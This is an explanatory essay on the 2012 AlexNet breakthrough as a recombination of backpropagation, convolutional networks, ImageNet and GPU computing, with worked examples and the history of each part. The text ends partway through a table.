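# The deep learning breakthrough of 2012 as a recombination of older components

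## What is meant by calling the 2012 breakthrough a recombination?

AlexNet is a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, then graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it with their adviser Geoffrey Hinton. In 2012 they entered it in the ImageNet contest, a yearly competition in which research teams trained systems on the same 1.2 million labelled photographs and tested them on new ones. AlexNet's top-5 error, the contest's measure of failure, was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Over the next year or two, most computer vision researchers switched to networks of the same kind, and people usually date the boom in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) from that autumn.

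Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who led the making of ImageNet, has described the 2012 breakthrough as the moment when "three fundamental elements of modern AI converged for the first time". She meant neural networks, big data and GPU computing, which uses graphics chips that Nvidia and others built for video games. Understanding AI's newsletter history *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes the remark from a talk she gave in September 2024. None of these elements was new in 2012. Researchers had experimented with simple networks since the late 1950s, Nvidia had sold GPUs since 1999, and Li's group had published ImageNet in 2009. AlexNet is therefore often called a recombination, meaning a new technology made by joining existing components.

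Calling the 2012 breakthrough a recombination can mean several things, some much easier to defend than others. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the contest was scored and how a network like AlexNet works.

### The contest and its score

Each photograph in the contest carried one label out of 1,000, because labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, so a system that answered "apple" would not really be wrong. The organisers therefore let each system name five categories per picture and counted the answer as right if any matched the label (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Top-5 error is the share of test pictures on which all five miss. Five random picks would give an error of 99.5%. The organisers also tried a stricter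 score that counted only the single best guess, and another that treated confusing two breeds of dog as less serious than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three scores ranked the teams in the same order, so the organisers kept top-5 error as the simplest.

The official ImageNet results list two AlexNet entries, under the team name SuperVision. One used extra images from the wider ImageNet collection and had an error of 15.3%, while the other used only the contest's images and had an error of 16.4%. Both entries averaged the outputs of several networks. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports an error of 18.2% for a single network. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, also combined several classifiers and did not report using extra images, so 16.4% against 26.2% is probably the fairest comparison.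 That gap is almost ten points, while the teams in second, third and fourth place finished within one point of each other.

The winners before and after 2012 put the gap in context. The figures up to 2013 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the later ones come from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The textbook also lists a trained person's error on the same task as about 5%.

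| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC team, hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox team, hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% (15.3% with extra images) |
| 2013 | Clarifai, convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet, convolutional network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet, convolutional network | 2.25% |

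"Hand-designed features" were formulas researchers devised to summarise the edges, texture and colour in small patches of a picture. A team computed these summaries first and then trained a fairly simple classifier on them. AlexNet took in the raw pixel values and learned its summaries during training, together with the rest of the network. The organisers changed some of the 1,000 categories from year to year, so small differences between rows mean little, but those changes don't explain the drop in 2012.

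### Weights, error and backpropagation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. It consists of simple units, each of which multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed rule. In AlexNet the rule replaced any negative sum with zero. Units that work side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. AlexNet took the pixel values of a photograph as input and produced 1,000 probabilities, one for each category. Without the fixed rule, extra layers would add nothing, just as multiplying by 0.5 and then by 2 is the same as multiplying once by 1.

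A neural network's weights start out random and are adjusted through training. For each training example, the programmer runs the network, measures how far its output is from the known answer (the error), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The hard part is finding the right direction for each weight, since a weight early in the network affects the output only through everything that comes after it, and backpropagation is the method for doing this.

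Two weights in a chain are enough to show how. The input is 1. The first weight is 0.5, so the middle value is 0.5. The second weight is 2, so the output is 1. Suppose that the correct output, the target, is 2, and take half the squared difference as the error:

error = ½ × (output − target)² = ½ × (1 − 2)² = 0.5

The calculation starts at the output and works backwards. As the output rises, the error changes at a rate of (output − target), which is −1, so a slightly higher output means a smaller error. The second weight multiplies a middle value of 0.5, so raising that weight raises the output half as fast. Its gradient, the rate at which the error changes as the weight rises, is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. Raising the first weight raises the middle value at the same rate, because the input is 1, and the second weight, which is 2, then doubles the effect on the output. The first weight's gradient is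 therefore −1 × 2 × 1 = −2.

Both gradients are negative, so both weights should go up, the first by more. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight moves from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second from 2 to 2.05. The output is now 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435, and the error has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.16. Repeating the calculation brings the output to about 1.70 and the error to about 0.04.

Raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.51 and leaving the other alone confirms the −2. The output becomes 1.02 and the error 0.4802, so the error falls by roughly 0.02 for a 0.01 rise in the weight. The obvious alternative to backpropagation is to do this for every weight in turn, rerunning the network each time. That is easy with two weights, but AlexNet had 60 million, so every training step would have taken 60 million runs. Backpropagation computes the −1 at the output once and reuses it for every weight further back,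 so one backward sweep yields all the gradients and takes about as much computation as an ordinary run. Krizhevsky and his co-authors fed in the photographs in batches of 128 and went through the whole set about 90 times, which comes to some 840,000 steps.

The gradient of −2 came from multiplying factors along the chain, and a longer chain has more factors. If ten successive layers each contribute a factor of 0.5, the gradient at the far end shrinks about a thousandfold and the weights in the earliest layers barely change. This is one reason networks with many layers were long considered untrainable.

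Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and most of the products do not depend on one another, so a chip can compute many of them at once. Drawing a game scene requires the same general kind of calculation. Hsu (2025), a historian at the Computer History Museum, explains in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that training a network takes a great deal of matrix multiplication, preferably in parallel, which is what 3D graphics chips do. From 2006, Nvidia offered CUDA, a platform that let programmers run their own non-graphics calculations on its GPUs.

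### Convolution, by counting weights

In a fully connected layer, every unit takes in every input, which requires a very large number of weights for images. A small greyscale image of a handwritten digit might have 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in all. A convolutional network moves a filter across this image, a square patch of, say, 5 by 5 weights. Starting in the top left corner, the network multiplies each of the 25 pixels under the patch by the corresponding weight, then adds up the products and one more adjustable number, the bias, to get the first output. It then shifts the patch one pixel and repeats the calculation. The patch fits in 24 positions across and 24 down, so the filter produces 576 outputs from the same 25 weights and one bias. A fully connected layer with 576 outputs would need a separate weight for every pairing of a pixel with an output, which is 784 × 576 = 451,584 weights,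 before any biases.

The saving depends on assuming that a small pattern, such as an edge, matters in much the same way wherever it appears in a picture, and that neighbouring pixels are more closely related than distant ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues call these assumptions "strong and mostly correct". A useful layer needs many filters because each responds to one kind of pattern, but a hundred filters contain only 2,600 numbers, well under 1% of the fully connected layer's total. A network with fewer weights to learn needs fewer labelled examples.

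Convolution saves much less arithmetic than it saves weights, though. The filter does 25 multiplications at each of 576 positions, 14,400 in total, compared with 451,584 for the fully connected layer. That is a reduction by a factor of about 30, while the number of weights fell by a factor of more than 17,000. Larger colour photographs, processed by hundreds of filters in several layers, still require a great many multiplications. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that, even with this design, convolutional networks had been "prohibitively expensive to apply in large scale to high-resolution images". GPUs removed that obstacle. The network's design therefore did much to ease the shortage of labelled images but eased the shortage of computing power only somewhat, and both shortages matter in explaining the 2012 result.

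### Technology as combination

Economists called this kind of joining "combination" long before computers existed. Schumpeter, writing about business in *The Theory of Economic Development* (1934; German original 1911), defined enterprise as the carrying out of "new combinations" and entrepreneurs as the people who carry them out. W. Brian Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, made combination the basis of a theory of technology in *The Nature of Technology* (2009).

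In *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, Arthur argues that people can build new devices and methods only out of existing ones, and that each new one can then become a part of later ones. His main example is the triode, a vacuum tube with a third electrode that the inventor Lee de Forest added in the early 1900s. De Forest hoped it would amplify radio signals, but at first it did not. In 1911 and 1912 several engineers, including de Forest, combined the triode with standard circuit parts to make a working amplifier. A slightly different arrangement gave an oscillator, which led to modern radio transmitters. In another arrangement the triode worked as a switch, which engineers used to build early computers. Arthur argues that penicillin also fits this pattern, though it looks like a plain discovery, because turning Alexander Fleming's mould into a treatment took existing methods for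 isolating, purifying and producing the active substance. He concedes that it is partly "a matter of taste" which of the many contributing methods one counts as a technology's parents.

Arthur does allow that some technologies do more than combine existing ones. In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, a magazine essay from the same year, he says they put a newly noticed phenomenon to use, as radar does with the fact that metal objects reflect radio waves, although even then people need existing equipment to exploit it. He also describes a computer experiment he ran with his colleague Wolfgang Polak. They gave a program one simple logic circuit, a list of useful functions, and the ability to wire circuits together at random. Any circuit that met a need on the list became a part for further combinations. Most combinations were useless, but after about a quarter of a million steps the program had arrived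 at an 8-bit adder, the core of a simple calculator. When the two men took the simpler needs off the list, the complicated circuits never appeared.

The experiment is highly simplified, but it fits the history of AlexNet's parts quite well. Each part had to be useful for something else before anyone combined them. Gamers bought GPUs, and banks began using convolutional networks to read cheques in the mid-1990s.

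Arthur's thesis, though, is too broad to distinguish AlexNet from other inventions, because he means it to hold for every technology. It would hold equally for an imaginary 2012 winner that used a brand-new learning method on a chip from the same year, because its makers would still have needed existing tools to build it. AlexNet was a recombination in this sense, but so was the jet engine. Most people who use the phrase about 2012 mean something stronger, usually one or more of three claims that need different evidence and can be true or false separately.

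### That the parts were old

The weakest of the three claims is that the main parts of AlexNet existed before 2012. Someone could refute it by naming a part that the system needed and that Krizhevsky and his colleagues were the first to make.

The claim holds for Li's list of three elements but is harder to defend on a longer list. The team also used dropout, a technique that switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step. Dropout came from Hinton's own group, and the team called it "recently-developed". They also wrote new GPU code. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on how finely the system is divided and on which parts count as main ones, a choice Arthur considers a matter of taste.

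Size raises a similar difficulty. The convolutional network that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the method, described in 1998 had 60,000 weights. AlexNet had a thousand times as many. The design was old, but no ready-made network of that size was available. It seems reasonable to call a method old if someone had published it and run it successfully at any scale. By that standard, AlexNet's size counts as an achievement of the recombination and should not also count as evidence that the parts were old.

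### That the joining produced the result

The next claim is that combining the parts caused the improvement, and that no new part accounts for it. If so, the parts were complements, meaning that the gain from having two of them together was larger than the sum of the gains from each alone. As Hsu puts it, "Each of these needed the other."

A network with many weights and few examples tends to overfit: it reproduces the labels of its training pictures and does badly on new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues estimate that one label out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, so the contest's 1.2 million photographs supply about 12 million bits to set 60 million weights. That was too little to prevent overfitting, and the team had to take further measures against it. The same calculation for Caltech 101, a dataset of 9,000 images in 101 categories that Li had built as a student, gives about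 60,000 bits, or a thousandth of a bit for each of AlexNet's weights. The calculation is crude, and later networks with far more weights than labels have done well, but it shows why a network of AlexNet's size would have been nearly pointless on the datasets of the early 2000s.

Computing speed also complemented the other components. According to Hsu, Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting and retraining the network before it beat its competitors. One training run took five to six days on two GPUs, and would have taken about nine months on a processor fifty times slower.

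DanNet, a convolutional network that Dan Cireşan and others trained on GPUs in Switzerland, won four image-recognition contests in 2011. Neural networks and GPUs had therefore already been combined, but the datasets were smaller than the one used in 2012, and the field of computer vision did not change course. This suggests that the larger dataset mattered to the 2012 breakthrough. It is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a field's response to a system depends on researchers' opinions as well as the system's performance.

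A rival account gives the credit to one part, the ImageNet dataset. In an epilogue added to a later reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues call ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". Schwarz (2025), in *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, a university history of the dataset, likewise writes that data "was the missing ingredient". Taken literally, this would mean the breakthrough came from a new dataset and the first team to use it well. But when several parts are all necessary, whichever arrives last will look like the cause, since everything else is already in place. The order in which the parts arrived therefore can't show which account is right. Ablations, experiments that remove or revert one part of a system and measure how much performance falls, can help.

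Another possibility fits poorly with both. Arthur's theory allows for newly noticed phenomena, and one could argue that AlexNet revealed one, which is that error kept falling as the network and the dataset grew. The team wrote in 2012 that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". If that regularity was the real discovery, combining the parts was the means of revealing it, somewhat as radio equipment revealed the phenomenon behind radar.

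### That someone could have predicted it

The strongest claim is that someone who knew the parts could have foreseen the result. This does not follow from the other two claims, though people often treat it as if it did. Arthur holds that every future technology will come from present ones, but he adds in the same sentence that "we cannot say exactly how".

Recombination is difficult partly because there are so many possible combinations. Fraser Institute's *Entrepreneurship, New Combinations of Resources, and the Profit-and-Loss System* (2022), an introduction to Schumpeter, illustrates this with a make-your-own pizza restaurant, where twenty toppings allow more than a million different pizzas. A researcher in 2008 had far more than twenty methods, datasets and machines to choose from, and most pairings would have been useless, so knowing all the parts was not enough to know which ones complemented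 each other.

A reader's comment under the Understanding AI article goes further, linking the story to Arthur and concluding that the conventional wisdom about neural networks had been right, since the components did not work until someone combined them. This goes too far. By one estimate, LeCun's networks at one point read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States, and Hinton's group got surprisingly good speech recognition from a GPU-trained network in 2009. But the comment does identify a real problem for forecasters, because tests of a component on its own, or with weak partners, are a poor guide to what it will do with strong ones. For example, a fair assessment of neural networks based on their results on 9,000 images would have been wrong about how they would perform with 1.2 million.

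How hard the prediction was also depends on how specific it had to be. Expecting larger networks to improve with more labelled images was much easier than predicting in 2010 that such a network would win the ImageNet contest two years later by ten points. Arthur's example of the triode shows a similar difference. De Forest expected his tube to amplify years before it did, but he was wrong about what that would take. Several engineers then developed the amplifier at almost the same time, which suggests that it had come within reach of anyone with the parts, though not that any of them could have predicted the year.

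Evidence for this last claim has to come from what people wrote, built or paid for before October 2012. Later explanations are easier to find but are much weaker evidence. For example, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in the prologue to the reprint that "we know what went wrong" with deep networks in the 1980s, which had needed far more labelled data and far more computation, but they wrote this after the 2012 result.

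## Where did the four main parts come from, and what were they built for?

The age of each of AlexNet's parts depends on what one counts as its start. Backpropagation, convolutional networks, ImageNet and GPU computing came from separate lines of work, and none of the people who began them was trying to build a neural network that recognises photographs.

### Backpropagation before neural networks

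By about 1960, engineers in control theory, the study of how to steer machines and processes, were already computing derivatives backwards through long chains of calculations. To choose a rocket's thrust at every moment so that it reaches its target on little fuel, an engineer starts from the end of the flight and works back through time, finding how much a small change at each moment would affect the fuel used and the final distance from the target. The engineer works backwards because thrust in the first second affects the end of the flight only through all the positions and speeds in between, much as an early weight in a network affects the output only through the later layers.

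Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory in Switzerland produced DanNet, lists work by Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961 among the early examples of the method behind backpropagation in his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). In 1962 Stuart Dreyfus derived the method using only the chain rule, the calculus formula for differentiating a function inside another function. Liu points out in *backstory of backpropagation* that control theory did not lack money or talent, since it mattered to both the space race and the missile race.

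These engineers passed derivatives from each stage of a calculation to the stage before it. They did not explicitly address links that skip stages, or the computation a program can save when most possible links are absent. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, described a method for calculations with any pattern of links in his 1970 master's thesis. Mathematicians call this general form of backpropagation "reverse mode". According to Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, the idea came to Linnainmaa one sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park.

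Linnainmaa's subject was rounding errors. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so every step of a long calculation can introduce a tiny mistake, and later steps may magnify it. Take a calculation with three steps:

3 + 4 = 7, then 7 × 100 = 700, then 700 − 650 = 50

Suppose the computer can be wrong by up to one part in a million at each step. A mistake in the 50 goes straight into the answer, so its sensitivity is 1. A mistake in the 700 also has a sensitivity of 1, because subtracting a fixed number leaves the mistake as it was. A mistake in the 7 has a sensitivity of 100, because the next step multiplies it by 100. Linnainmaa's estimate multiplies each result by its sensitivity, adds up the products, and multiplies the total by the rounding fraction:

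largest likely error ≈ 0.000001 × (1 × 50 + 1 × 700 + 100 × 7) = 0.00145

The total error is 29 parts in a million of the final answer, although no single step lost more than one part in a million. One sweep from the last step to the first gives the sensitivities, which are the same quantities as the gradients in a neural network. Linnainmaa used them to find how much damage an accidental change at each step would do, while someone training a network uses them to find how much a deliberate change to each weight would help.

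Backpropagation is efficient for other functions as well as neural networks. In 1982 the optimisation specialist Philip Wolfe complained that many people still thought gradients took a lot of computation, when computing a function and its gradient together usually took 1.5 times as much as computing the function alone. Griewank shows that the gradient takes at most a small fixed multiple of the computation needed for the function, however many variables there are. For a calculation made of additions and multiplications, that multiple is three if only the multiplications are counted.

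The guarantee has two conditions that matter for neural networks. First, the calculation must end in a single number, because the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of final results. Training meets this condition because the programmer combines the network's 1,000 outputs into one error. Second, the program must store the intermediate results or compute them again, because the backward sweep needs them in reverse order.

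Linnainmaa did not present his method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and he published none of it in English until 1976. Griewank writes that there was little response until he telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s. By then several others had found the same method. Griewank credits Ostrowski, who worked on models of chemical processes, with discovering and using it about five years before Linnainmaa. Bernt Speelpenning reached it in 1980 through compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine. Griewank rediscovered it in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to name a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much work as the function itself. These independent discoveries suggest that the algorithm was not very hard to find for anyone with a long calculation to differentiate, though it was apparently harder to see that it could train a neural network.

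### From Werbos to the 1986 paper

Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, did see it. His aim was a mathematical model of intelligence, and by his own account he got to backpropagation by translating Freud's idea of "psychic energy" into equations. Werbos (1990), in *Backpropagation Through Time*, recalls that when he presented the method to the Harvard faculty in 1972 they doubted, legitimately in his view, that such complicated calculations were valid. He answered with a proof of a more general chain rule, which he illustrates with two equations:

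z₂ = 4 × z₁

z₃ = 3 × z₁ + 5 × z₂

Raising z₁ by 1 raises z₃ by 3 directly. It also raises z₂ by 4, and each unit of z₂ adds 5 to z₃, so the indirect effect is 5 × 4 = 20 and the total effect is 23. Werbos's rule collects all direct and indirect effects in a single backward pass. These include effects that skip a stage, which the control engineers had not treated explicitly.

Werbos told an interviewer in 1993 that his thesis committee had first thought the idea would not work and later thought it too simple for a Harvard doctorate. Liu, who reproduces much of the interview, also relates that Werbos asked the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky for support, but Minsky refused, saying everybody knew that a neuron outputs only a 1 or a 0. Backpropagation does not work with such units because they have no useful gradient: a slight change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged. Bernard Widrow,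 an engineer who spent years in the 1960s trying to train two-layer networks of these units, later said his group would have "given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation.

Werbos's doctoral committee wanted an application, and the political scientist Karl Deutsch had one in his theory of nationalism, which ten of his graduate students had failed to fit to real data. Werbos used backpropagation to fit a forecasting model to the data, which he calls the method's first practical application, and received his doctorate in 1974. The thesis, whose title mentions behavioural sciences but not neural networks, had few readers. Laveen Kanal, a pattern recognition researcher, borrowed a copy in 1975 and later admitted that it soon got buried under the paper on his desk. Much of this story comes from Werbos himself, some twenty years later, but Kanal's admission supports the claim that researchers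 who could have used the method did not notice it. Werbos did not publish a version aimed at neural networks until the early 1980s.

David Rumelhart, a cognitive scientist at the University of California San Diego, found backpropagation in 1982 without knowing any of this. He started from the rule Widrow had used to train a single layer and extended it to several by replacing the 0-or-1 units with smooth ones, which he could treat as nearly linear for small changes.

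Hinton, who was working with him, was unimpressed and argued that training would get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change can improve although better settings exist elsewhere. He spent more than a year on a rival kind of network, the Boltzmann machine, but made slow progress and returned to backpropagation. None of the ten students he asked would write the program, so he wrote it himself over a weekend. His first test had eight inputs, three units in the middle and eight outputs, and the network had to switch on the output that matched the input. Hinton expected the three middle units to learn a binary code, which has exactly eight patterns. The weights looked wrong to him, and he concluded that backpropagation didn't work very well, until he checked the error and found that it was zero.

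*Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), published in *Nature*, made backpropagation famous. It presents the method as "a new learning procedure" but emphasizes its effect on the hidden units, those between input and output. These units come to represent important features of the task without anyone specifying those features in advance. The experiments were also cheaper than they would have been earlier, since computing in 1985 cost about a thousandth of what it had in 1970.

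The paper cites a 1985 article by Yann LeCun, who had found a similar scheme, but cites neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos. In a longer book chapter, also from 1986, Rumelhart and his co-authors say that Parker independently derived a similar method in 1985. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), they learned of Parker's work only after their own discovery, and Werbos's work went unappreciated until Parker came across it.

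By 2011 backpropagation was well known but had lost much of its prestige. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Hinton recalled that support vector machines, which separate categories with the widest possible margin, did better on handwritten digits, which had been backpropagation's showpiece. Many researchers also believed that a network with many layers needed preliminary training on unlabelled data before backpropagation could work. In 2010 Dan Cireşan, in Schmidhuber's group, showed otherwise by training a deep network with plain backpropagation on GPUs and setting a record on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

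### The dispute over who invented it

When Hinton won the 2019 Honda Prize, the press release credited him with creating backpropagation, among other things. Schmidhuber responded with a critique listing six attributions he considered false or misleading. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports Hinton's reply on Reddit, where he said he had never claimed to have invented the method. He wrote that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the group had failed to cite them because it did not know the history. Hinton did claim to have shown clearly that backpropagation "could learn interesting internal representations", which he believed made it popular.

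In *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022), Schmidhuber credits Kelley with a precursor of backpropagation in 1960, Linnainmaa with first publishing the general method in 1970, and Werbos with proposing it for neural networks in 1982. On this account, the 1986 paper is an experimental analysis of a known method. Schmidhuber also disputes the claim that nobody could train networks of several layers before the 1980s. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa were training them in Soviet Ukraine in 1965, adding one layer at a time and fitting each by regression. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers. In 1967 Shun-Ichi Amari proposed adjusting all the layers together slightly after each example. His network had five layers, two of which could learn.

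Schmidhuber and Hinton agree on most of this history and disagree mainly about what counts as an invention. Schmidhuber holds that the inventor is the first to publish a method, that whoever popularises it deserves credit only for popularising it, and that a reinventor who later learns of earlier work must say so. He complains that several of the researchers who republished backpropagation in the 1980s left out the earlier work even in later surveys. In his reply, Hinton gives more weight to showing what a method can do. Rumelhart made a similar point in a 1995 interview, saying that there had been several independent discoveries but "no one had really done anything with them".

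Liu separates priority, which means being first, from paternity, which means that later work descends from yours. Liu credits Linnainmaa only with priority, Rumelhart only with paternity, and Werbos with both, and so considers Werbos the true originator of backpropagation. This seems too generous to Werbos, at least for the line that leads to AlexNet. Linnainmaa's thesis came before his, and Rumelhart, through whom the method reached Hinton and eventually Hinton's students, said he had not known of Werbos's work.

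Going by first publication does not fully settle where backpropagation came from either, because the date depends on how general the method has to be. Kelley published a special case in 1960, and Ostrowski was apparently using the reverse mode before Linnainmaa wrote his thesis.

The dispute over backpropagation's origin affects its age, but not the conclusion that AlexNet was built from older parts. Even by the latest defensible date, 1986, backpropagation was 26 years old when AlexNet won. The 1986 work was itself a recombination of a method for differentiating long calculations, layered networks with smooth units, and computers cheap enough to try them on. Hinton's claim to credit rests on the results of joining them, and people make much the same claim for AlexNet.

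### Convolutional networks: from cats to cheques

Convolutional networks began in neurophysiology. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied individual cells in the visual cortex of cats to understand vision, not to design a machine. Some cells, which they called simple, fired when the animal saw an edge at a particular angle. Others, which they called complex, also responded to edges, but the edge's exact position mattered less.

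Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked in Tokyo at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, used the finding to build a network called the neocognitron in 1979. History of Information's *The Neocognitron, Perhaps the Earliest Multilayered Artificial Neural Network* lists handwritten character recognition among its uses. The neocognitron alternated two kinds of layer. One slid small filters across the image, as later convolutional networks do, and corresponded to the simple cells. The other, a subsampling layer, corresponded to the complex cells. Each of its units became active if at least one of a group of neighbouring units below it was active. If a pen stroke moved slightly to the left, a different unit in the group would respond, but the unit above would stay active.

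This is very close to the layout of modern convolutional networks. Fukushima had also introduced the rule that replaces negative sums with zero in 1969, and AlexNet's units would later follow it. But he did not train the neocognitron with backpropagation. He either set the weights by hand or let the units compete, so that whichever responded most strongly to a pattern learned to respond to it still more. This learning used no feedback about whether the network's answers were right.

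Several people then combined the design with backpropagation. Alex Waibel did so for speech in 1987 and called the result a time-delay network. LeCun did so for images. He spent a year as a researcher in Hinton's group at Toronto, where, according to Hsu, he showed that convolutional networks trained by backpropagation could recognise handwritten numbers very well. In 1988 he moved to Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, and his team's work on images from 1989 onwards set the pattern for others.

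The original purposes were reading post and bank cheques. In 1990 Werbos used handwritten ZIP codes as his textbook example of a problem for backpropagation, and he mentioned that AT&T had built a real system to read them. In his version each digit is a grid of 19 by 20 points, or 380 numbers. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, the size Schmidhuber gives for the 2012 contest, has about 197,000 numbers, roughly 500 times as many. The cheque readers that banks adopted in the mid-1990s came out of the same work on small, clean images of digits.

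The method gave poor results when LeCun and others tried it on larger and more complicated pictures, and it fell out of fashion. Researchers kept improving the design, though. In 1990 Yamaguchi and colleagues introduced max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small group, for speech networks. Juan Weng and colleagues brought it to image networks in 1993. By 2011 the design was winning contests again with DanNet.

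Schmidhuber credits Fukushima with the basic architecture of the convolutional network and describes LeCun's work as improvements to it, whereas Understanding AI says LeCun developed the network. Both descriptions are defensible, because AlexNet used Fukushima's layout and LeCun's method of training it.

### ImageNet: a combination in itself

Fei-Fei Li learned the value of data from Caltech 101, a dataset she built as a student. Her own algorithms did better when she trained them on it, and other researchers used it to compare their systems. When she became a professor at Princeton in January 2007, she wanted something far larger. The vision scientist Irving Biederman had estimated that a person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object, and Li wondered whether a dataset could cover them all. She meant the dataset for computer vision in general, and her team was hardly thinking about neural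 networks.

The project needed a list of categories, photographs of each, and people to check the photographs. Li got all three from resources that others had built for different purposes. The list came from WordNet, a database that organises some 140,000 English words by how they are related. A Princeton colleague told Li about it. She removed the verbs and adjectives, along with nouns for things nobody can photograph, such as "truth", which left about 22,000 categories.

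Google's image search supplied the candidate photographs. It is designed to help people find pictures on the web and matches words to images only roughly, so a person had to check each candidate. Li had done this herself for Caltech 101, over a few months, but for ImageNet she planned to hire dozens of undergraduates. Even after she and her graduate student Jia Deng streamlined the work, for example by downloading the candidates in advance, they calculated that it would take more than 18 years.

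Amazon Mechanical Turk saved the project. Amazon had launched it a couple of years earlier as an online marketplace where anyone could pay strangers around the world to do small tasks. Li's team could hire as many people as it needed, for as long as there was work, and pay them less than students. The time needed fell from 18 years to about two, mainly because the workforce was larger, since a stranger takes about as long as a student to decide whether a picture shows an ambulance.

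Three people checked each of the 14 million images in the final collection, which makes at least 42 million judgements, not counting the candidates they rejected. Over two years, that is more than 57,000 a day. Li has written that the two years put her laboratory "on the knife-edge of our finances".

This history fits Arthur's account of technology very well, since one of AlexNet's components, ImageNet, was itself a combination of existing ones. WordNet and image search were available earlier, but nobody could have labelled ImageNet's pictures this way before Mechanical Turk opened, around 2005.

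Other researchers did not treat ImageNet as a breakthrough. When Li submitted the paper to the main American computer vision conference in 2009, the organisers accepted it but gave her a poster session, where authors stand beside a printed sheet and answer questions from people who stop. This disappointed her after so much work. She started the yearly contest to draw attention to the dataset. Eleven teams took part in 2010 and fewer in 2011. At the end of 2011, ImageNet was complete and free to use, but it had not yet produced the progress Li had hoped for, and she was beginning to wonder whether her bet had failed.

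### GPUs: chips that gamers paid for

A computer's main processor, the CPU, does calculations largely one after another. This is too slow for games that draw a three-dimensional world many times a second. Different parts of the screen can mostly be drawn independently, so a GPU contains many small processors that each draw their own area.

Researchers tried several times in the 1990s to build special hardware for neural networks, but that work did not finance these chips. Schmidhuber argues in his survey that the huge, competitive market for games pushed their prices down. A laboratory could then buy a gamer's graphics card that sped up the training of a network fifty times or more.

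Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, hoped CUDA would win over scientists who needed heavy computing for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration. Nvidia announced the platform in late 2006 and, according to Hsu, released it in 2007. A CUDA programmer writes a short program called a kernel, which many of the chip's small processors run at the same time on different pieces of the data.

Investors were dismayed. Ben Gilbert, who hosts a podcast on the history of companies, described Nvidia as spending many billions on "an obscure corner of academic and scientific computing". By the end of 2008 the company's share price had fallen by 70%, and some board members feared that a corporate raider would take advantage of the low price to take Nvidia over. The world's stock markets crashed that year, so CUDA wasn't the only cause of the fall. The download figures are a more direct sign of doubt,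 or at least of limited demand. They peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. In 2011, a year before CUDA became essential to AI, its popularity was still declining.

Researchers were trying neural networks on GPUs before CUDA existed. *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (Dean, 2022), a history of AI hardware by one of Google's leading engineers, describes two of the early tests. In 2004, Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran a neural network algorithm nearly twenty times faster on a GPU than without one. Schmidhuber adds that this network was shallow, meaning it had few layers. In 2008, by Dean's dating, Rajat Raina and colleagues reported running unsupervised learning algorithms, which look for patterns in unlabeled data, at up to 72.6 times the speed of the best CPU version.

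The rise from 20 to 72.6 does not measure how much GPUs improved in four years, because both the algorithms and the chips differed. A speed-up also depends on the CPU program used for comparison, and a carelessly written one exaggerates it. Raina and colleagues compared against the best CPU version, which makes their number more convincing, though "up to" means it was the most favourable case they tried.

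The two early tests showed that GPUs gave a large gain in speed, but neither closely resembled AlexNet, which learned from labelled photographs through many layers. Closer precedents were the GPU versions of convolutional networks trained on labelled examples. The first date from 2006, according to Schmidhuber's survey, and Cireşan's much deeper and faster ones followed in 2011.

In 2009, after his group's success with speech, Hinton told an audience of about a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards. He then wrote to Nvidia to mention this and ask for a free one, but the company refused. Nvidia had built its platform for scientists in general and evidently did not yet see neural network researchers as customers worth pursuing.

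### How old the parts were in 2012

Backpropagation and convolutional networks each appear twice in the table because each was invented years before it was used successfully, backpropagation in neural networks and convolutional networks on images.

| Part | Year | Original purpose | Years elapsed by 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, general method (Linnainmaa) | 1970 | Estimating rounding errors | 42 |
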